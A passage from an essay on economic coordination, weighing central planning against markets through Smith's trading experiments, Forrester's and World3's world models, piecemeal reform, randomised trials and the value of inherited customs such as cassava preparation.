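Finally, they compare how many messages a market and a plan require. In their model of a market, each firm asks each supplier for a price, the supplier replies, the firm sends an order, and the supplier sends a delivery note with the goods. With 1,000 firms and 20 suppliers each, that makes 80,000 messages a round. In the planned economy, firms describe their production methods to the planners once, then send only orders, delivery notes and short stock reports, or about 40,000 messages a round. The planners also reach the answer sooner, because firms in a market have to make and sell real goods before they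 learn that a price is wrong, while a computer can run a dozen rounds of calculation in under an hour.

The saving in messages depends on production methods staying the same. By Cockshott and Cottrell's own count, describing the methods takes about as much information as exchanging the prices, so the saving would disappear if methods changed every round. Hayek thought economic problems arise only because things change. Cockshott and Cottrell's model also assumes that what consumers buy doesn't depend on prices, which makes the calculation much easier. The hard cases that Deligkas and colleagues found arise from buyers' preferences. But if no fast method can find the right prices in those cases, markets can't be relied on to find them quickly either.

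Cockshott and Cottrell deliberately say little about incentives. If a factory manager expects the planners to base his target on what he reports, he has a reason to understate what his factory can make. Faster computers would process his report sooner, but he would still have that reason to understate.

### Markets in a laboratory

Vernon Smith, who shared the Nobel prize in economics with Kahneman, tested what markets can do when no trader has full information. *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (Smith, 2002) reviews the results. In a typical experiment, each buyer learns privately what a token is worth to her, and each seller learns privately what a token costs him to supply. Each keeps the difference between that figure and the price. Anyone may announce a bid or an offer at any time, and a trade takes place when someone accepts. In the small invented market below,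 each person trades at most one token.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's value | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Seller's cost | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

At any price between 7 and 8, three buyers want a token and three sellers will supply one. The tokens are worth 30 in total to those buyers and cost those sellers 15 in total, so the gain is 15, the most this market can produce. If instead the fourth buyer trades with the first seller, the first buyer with the fourth seller, and the second and third buyers with the second and third sellers, the total gain is 3 + 3 + 5 + 1 = 12, and the market is 80 per cent efficient.

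In hundreds of experiments, prices settled near the predicted level, often with only three or four buyers and as many sellers. In one set, undergraduates traded two goods, and the value of each good to them depended on the price of the other. The experimenters needed four nonlinear equations to work out the right prices. The students could not have solved these equations, but their trading reached the same prices after several rounds. In a few small comparisons, markets took longer to settle, or failed to, when traders had complete information.

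The students didn't need good intuition about the market either. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people with computer programs that made random bids and offers, restricted only so that no program could buy for more than its value or sell for less than its cost. The markets still came close to 100 per cent efficiency, which LiCalzi (2011) describes as similar to what people achieve. The invented market shows why this can happen. The first buyer can afford to trade with any of the five sellers, while the fifth buyer can afford only the first seller, so random bids tend to favour the trades with the largest gains. The rules of the market produce much of the efficiency that people would otherwise credit to the traders.

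Markets can also work well when people hide what they want. In one type of auction, traders' bids and offers sometimes revealed as little as 5 to 10 per cent of the possible gains from trade, but the traders still achieved 95 to 100 per cent of them. A trader who held out for too much lost the deal to someone else. The factory manager who understates his capacity to the planners does not face this competition.

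Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade shares that pay out according to each candidate's share of the vote. If a share would pay $2.50 for a candidate who won every vote, a price of $1.075 amounts to a forecast that the candidate will win 43 per cent. Smith reports that in 49 of these markets in 13 countries, closing prices missed the result by an average of 1.5 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for exit polls. Traders tended to hold shares in candidates they liked, but those who set the prices did this less. In a smaller set of 15 national elections, the markets beat the polls in 9, which could easily be luck.

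### When traders guess what others will pay

People do worse when they trade something they can resell. In 1988 Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams reported on markets for a share that paid an average of 24 cents in each of 15 periods and then became worthless. Everyone knew this, so anyone could work out that the share was worth about $3.60 at the start and $2.40 with ten periods left. Even so, the price often rose far above the share's value and crashed before the end. Bubbles became rarer when the same people traded again, but later experiments showed that bubbles could return even among experienced traders when conditions changed.

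A buyer in the token market who pays more than her token is worth is certain to lose money. But someone who pays $5 for a share worth $2.40 still makes a profit if another trader later pays $6. A share buyer therefore has to guess what other people will guess, and the price begins to reflect those guesses more and the share's payout less. Smith cites a similar result from Ross Miller, who used programs that trade at random. When Miller linked two markets for the same good at different times, bubbles appeared and efficiency fell from about 94 to 88 per cent.

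Houses and company shares are more like the laboratory share than the tokens, since people buy them partly to sell them later. The cannery owner can learn a good deal from the price of tin, but a family deciding whether to buy a house should be more careful about treating its price as evidence of what it will be worth in ten years.

### Order that people design and order that evolves

Smith uses these experiments to distinguish two kinds of rationality. Constructivist rationality, as he calls it following Hayek, is the deliberate reasoning by which people create some rules and institutions. Ecological rationality is the good sense in rules and institutions that emerge from many people's dealings without anyone planning them. For example, when the United States stopped controlling airline routes in 1978, airlines began sending passengers through large hub airports, which Smith says no one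 had predicted. Travellers turned out to value frequent flights, and airlines could fill them between smaller cities only by using a hub.

California's electricity reforms are Smith's example of a design that failed. The state freed wholesale prices but kept household prices fixed. When hot weather and low rainfall made power scarce, distributors sometimes paid ten times what they could charge for it, and customers had no reason to wait until evening to run the washing machine. By Smith's account, the distributors lost about $15 billion. Most analysts put more blame on a rule that stopped distributors from signing long-term contracts.

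Smith and two colleagues tried a remedy in the laboratory. In one version of their market, computer buyers paid whatever price supply and demand produced, and prices were high and erratic. In the other, people did the buying and could refuse up to 16 per cent of peak demand. Prices then fell close to the competitive level and hardly varied. Smith therefore accepts deliberate design, but he wants designers to test their rules and change them when the results are poor.

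### Forrester's model of the world

Forrester thought people were bad at working out consequences, and formal models can help with this. He applied the idea at General Electric's refrigerator factory in Kentucky, where, according to Works in Progress, he reduced the swings by basing production on longer-term sales and getting information to the factory sooner.

In 1970 he applied the same method to the whole world. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), he sketched the model on a flight home from a meeting of the Club of Rome, a group of scientists and business leaders worried about the future. The model linked population, capital, natural resources, pollution and farming, and a computer calculated their levels from 1900 to 2100.

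In the basic run, the quality of life peaked in the 1950s, and by about 2020 it had fallen far enough to stop population growth. Forrester then tried remedies in the model. When he cut the rate of resource use by 75 per cent after 1970, pollution grew until the population collapsed to a sixth of its peak within 20 years. When he also sped up investment and halved the pollution from each factory, the collapse came later and killed more people.

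| | Forrester's basic run | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Stops growing at about 2020 | 8.2 billion in 2024 and still growing |
| Living standards | Decline from the 1950s | World output about five times its 1970 level, after inflation |

*Growing or shrinking?* (Foxen, 2024) reports that the United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* attributes the peak to people having fewer children, whereas in Forrester's basic run worsening conditions stop the growth. Output has grown more than twice as fast as population, but Forrester's measure of the quality of life also counts crowding and pollution, so output alone doesn't test it. Works in Progress reports that the death rate from air pollution almost halved between 1990 and 2021.

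The computer made no mistake in tracing Forrester's assumptions. The assumptions were the problem, as one of the model's equations shows:

Resources used each year = population × normal use per person × a factor that rises with the standard of living

This equation doesn't account for people using less of a resource when it becomes scarce. In Hayek's example, users cut back as soon as the price of tin rises, but Forrester's model had no prices. The Cultural Evolution Society's *World Dynamics*, a teaching text, points out that the model also had no technological progress. A person could have worked out both effects in her head, so here the model left out things that people are fairly good at noticing.

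The 1971 review *Quo Vadis, U.N.O.?* quotes a member of the Club of Rome who complained that Forrester based the relations in his model on judgement, without checking them against data, and so would tend to confirm his prejudices. Forrester replied that everyone who makes a decision about society uses a model, usually a vague mental one, and that critics should offer a better model in equal detail.

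His colleagues produced a larger model, World3, for the book *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It has about 150 equations and more than 400 numbers that somebody had to choose. An example in American Scientist shows how much can depend on a small choice. Poor food and poor health care both shorten lives, but the modeller has to decide how to combine their effects. Suppose each alone would cut life expectancy by 30 per cent, from 70 years to 49. Multiplying the effects gives about 34 years (70 × 0.7 × 0.7), while adding the losses gives 28 (70 − 21 − 21).

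World3 has a better record than Forrester's first model. In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington compared four of its scenarios with data. In an article for the Club of Rome, which had commissioned the original study, she called the close match with all four a testament to the model's accuracy. But the scenarios include both a collapse and a stable world, so we can't tell from data that match them all which is coming. In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2024), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the model's numbers to fit recent data. The model still produced a collapse, with higher peaks a few years later than in the original, and we will soon be able to test that prediction.

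Fitting a model to the past can also make it look better than it is. *Economic World Model* (2026) describes a simulation of a whole economy that the researchers adjusted to match the years 2015 to 2019. The adjustment reduced the error by 45 per cent on the runs used for fitting, by 33 per cent on new runs for the same years, and by only 17 per cent for 2020 to 2025, which included the pandemic.

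Relying on his model, Forrester advised a congressional committee to slow population growth by limiting investment in industry and food production. If poor countries had done this in the 1970s, many of their people would have gone without food and income to avoid a disaster that the model had predicted incorrectly. A minister who tries a policy in one town first does less harm if the theory behind it is wrong.

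### Reform in small steps

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued for what he called piecemeal social engineering, in which reformers pick an urgent evil, change one institution, and compare the results with what they expected. Someone who redesigns a whole society at once can't tell which change caused which result, and by then is too committed to the plan to admit that it failed.

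In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" that good administrators can't list every aim and every policy, so they compare a few options that differ slightly from what they are doing now. They have seen the current policy's results, so they need to predict only the effect of the difference, which suits minds that can consider only one thing at a time. If they overlook something, the people it hurts will complain, and the administrators can correct it in the next step.

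Works in Progress supports this with examples from the history of technology. The first public electricity supply began in Godalming, England, in 1881 with a few lamps and a water wheel, and engineers spent decades extending such systems. In contrast, the American government designed its health insurance website, HealthCare.gov, to connect 36 state marketplaces with eight federal agencies from the start, and technical faults locked out millions of people at its launch. These examples are suggestive, but they may not be representative, because small projects that failed are easy to forget.

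A small trial can also show, at little expense, that a plausible idea doesn't work. Smith describes how Puget Sound Energy, an electricity company in Washington State, charged customers less at quiet times of day. After the company revised the scheme in 2002, most participants paid slightly more than they would have on the ordinary rate, and the company proposed to end the scheme early.

Trials are more convincing when chance decides who takes part. In 1997 Mexico began giving cash to poor mothers who kept their children in school, and chose at random which of 506 villages got it first. Enrolment rose most among girls starting secondary school. The villages that had to wait showed what would have happened without the money, a comparison that voters judging a tariff never get.

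### What a small trial cannot show

A successful trial can mislead when the people in it gain at the expense of others. Suppose a town has 200 people looking for work and 100 vacancies, so half of them will find a job. A charity coaches 20 of them for interviews, and 14 (70 per cent) are hired instead of the usual 10. The other 180 compete for the remaining 86 jobs, and only 48 per cent succeed. The difference makes the coaching look excellent, but if the charity coached all 200, half of them would still be without a job because there are only 100 vacancies.

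Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and three colleagues designed a French experiment, published in 2013, to test whether helping some jobseekers hurts the chances of others. Across 235 local job centres, they varied the share of young jobseekers in each area who were offered help, from none to all. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job than others in the same area. Much of that gain came at the expense of people without the offer, especially where jobs were scarce, and the gain did not last. The programme did very little good overall, though an ordinary trial would have counted it as a success.

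This design works when a country has many separate local markets. It can't test a central bank's interest rate or a national tariff, because everyone in the country faces the same one. Laboratory markets include the equilibrium effects, since every trader adjusts to the new rules, but they have few traders, who play for small sums.

Small steps can also fail when a reform works only as a whole. In September 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night. The reform worked, but a trial with one driver in ten would have been a disaster. Cockshott and Cottrell make a similar criticism of markets. Because a market moves from one state of the economy to a nearby one, they argue, it may stop at the best state within reach and miss a better one further away.

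### Learning from inherited practice

Some customs come from centuries of trial and error. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. The women scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Simply boiling the roots removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but some of the poison remains and can cause illness years later. A cook who skipped the tedious steps would save time every day and probably never connect the illness with her cooking. The illness comes too late for experience to teach her what each step is for, but she can do well by copying her mother.

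The political scientist James Scott described the opposite case in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). From the late eighteenth century, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species to get timber they could count and sell. The first generation of trees grew well, but yields fell after the second planting because clearing the undergrowth and fallen wood had damaged the soil. Villagers also lost the fodder, firewood and medicines they gathered there. Scott thought officials repeatedly make this mistake because they record only a few features of a place and treat local know-how as backward.

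These cases support the sceptical argument's missing premise for custom, but not for a person's first reaction to a question about tariffs. Even a custom can last for reasons unrelated to whether it helps people. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, partly because women with unbound feet had more trouble finding a husband. Cockshott and Cottrell add that evolution needs many competing versions to select from. Villages that cook differently provide such versions, but there is only one international economy, so we can learn little from its survival about whether another would work better.

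Customs are least reliable when conditions change. For decades before 1914, prices in Germany were fairly stable, and careful families put their savings in banks and government bonds. In 1923 hyperinflation wiped out those savings. People who had followed their parents' good advice lost more than those who had borrowed. Cassava caused similar trouble when Portuguese traders took it to Africa in the sixteenth century without the Amazonian way of preparing it, and some communities there still suffer from cyanide poisoning.

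A chemist who knows that the washing and waiting remove cyanide can tell those communities which steps they need. She can also tell cooks who grow a sweet variety, which contains much less cyanide, that they can safely skip some of the work.
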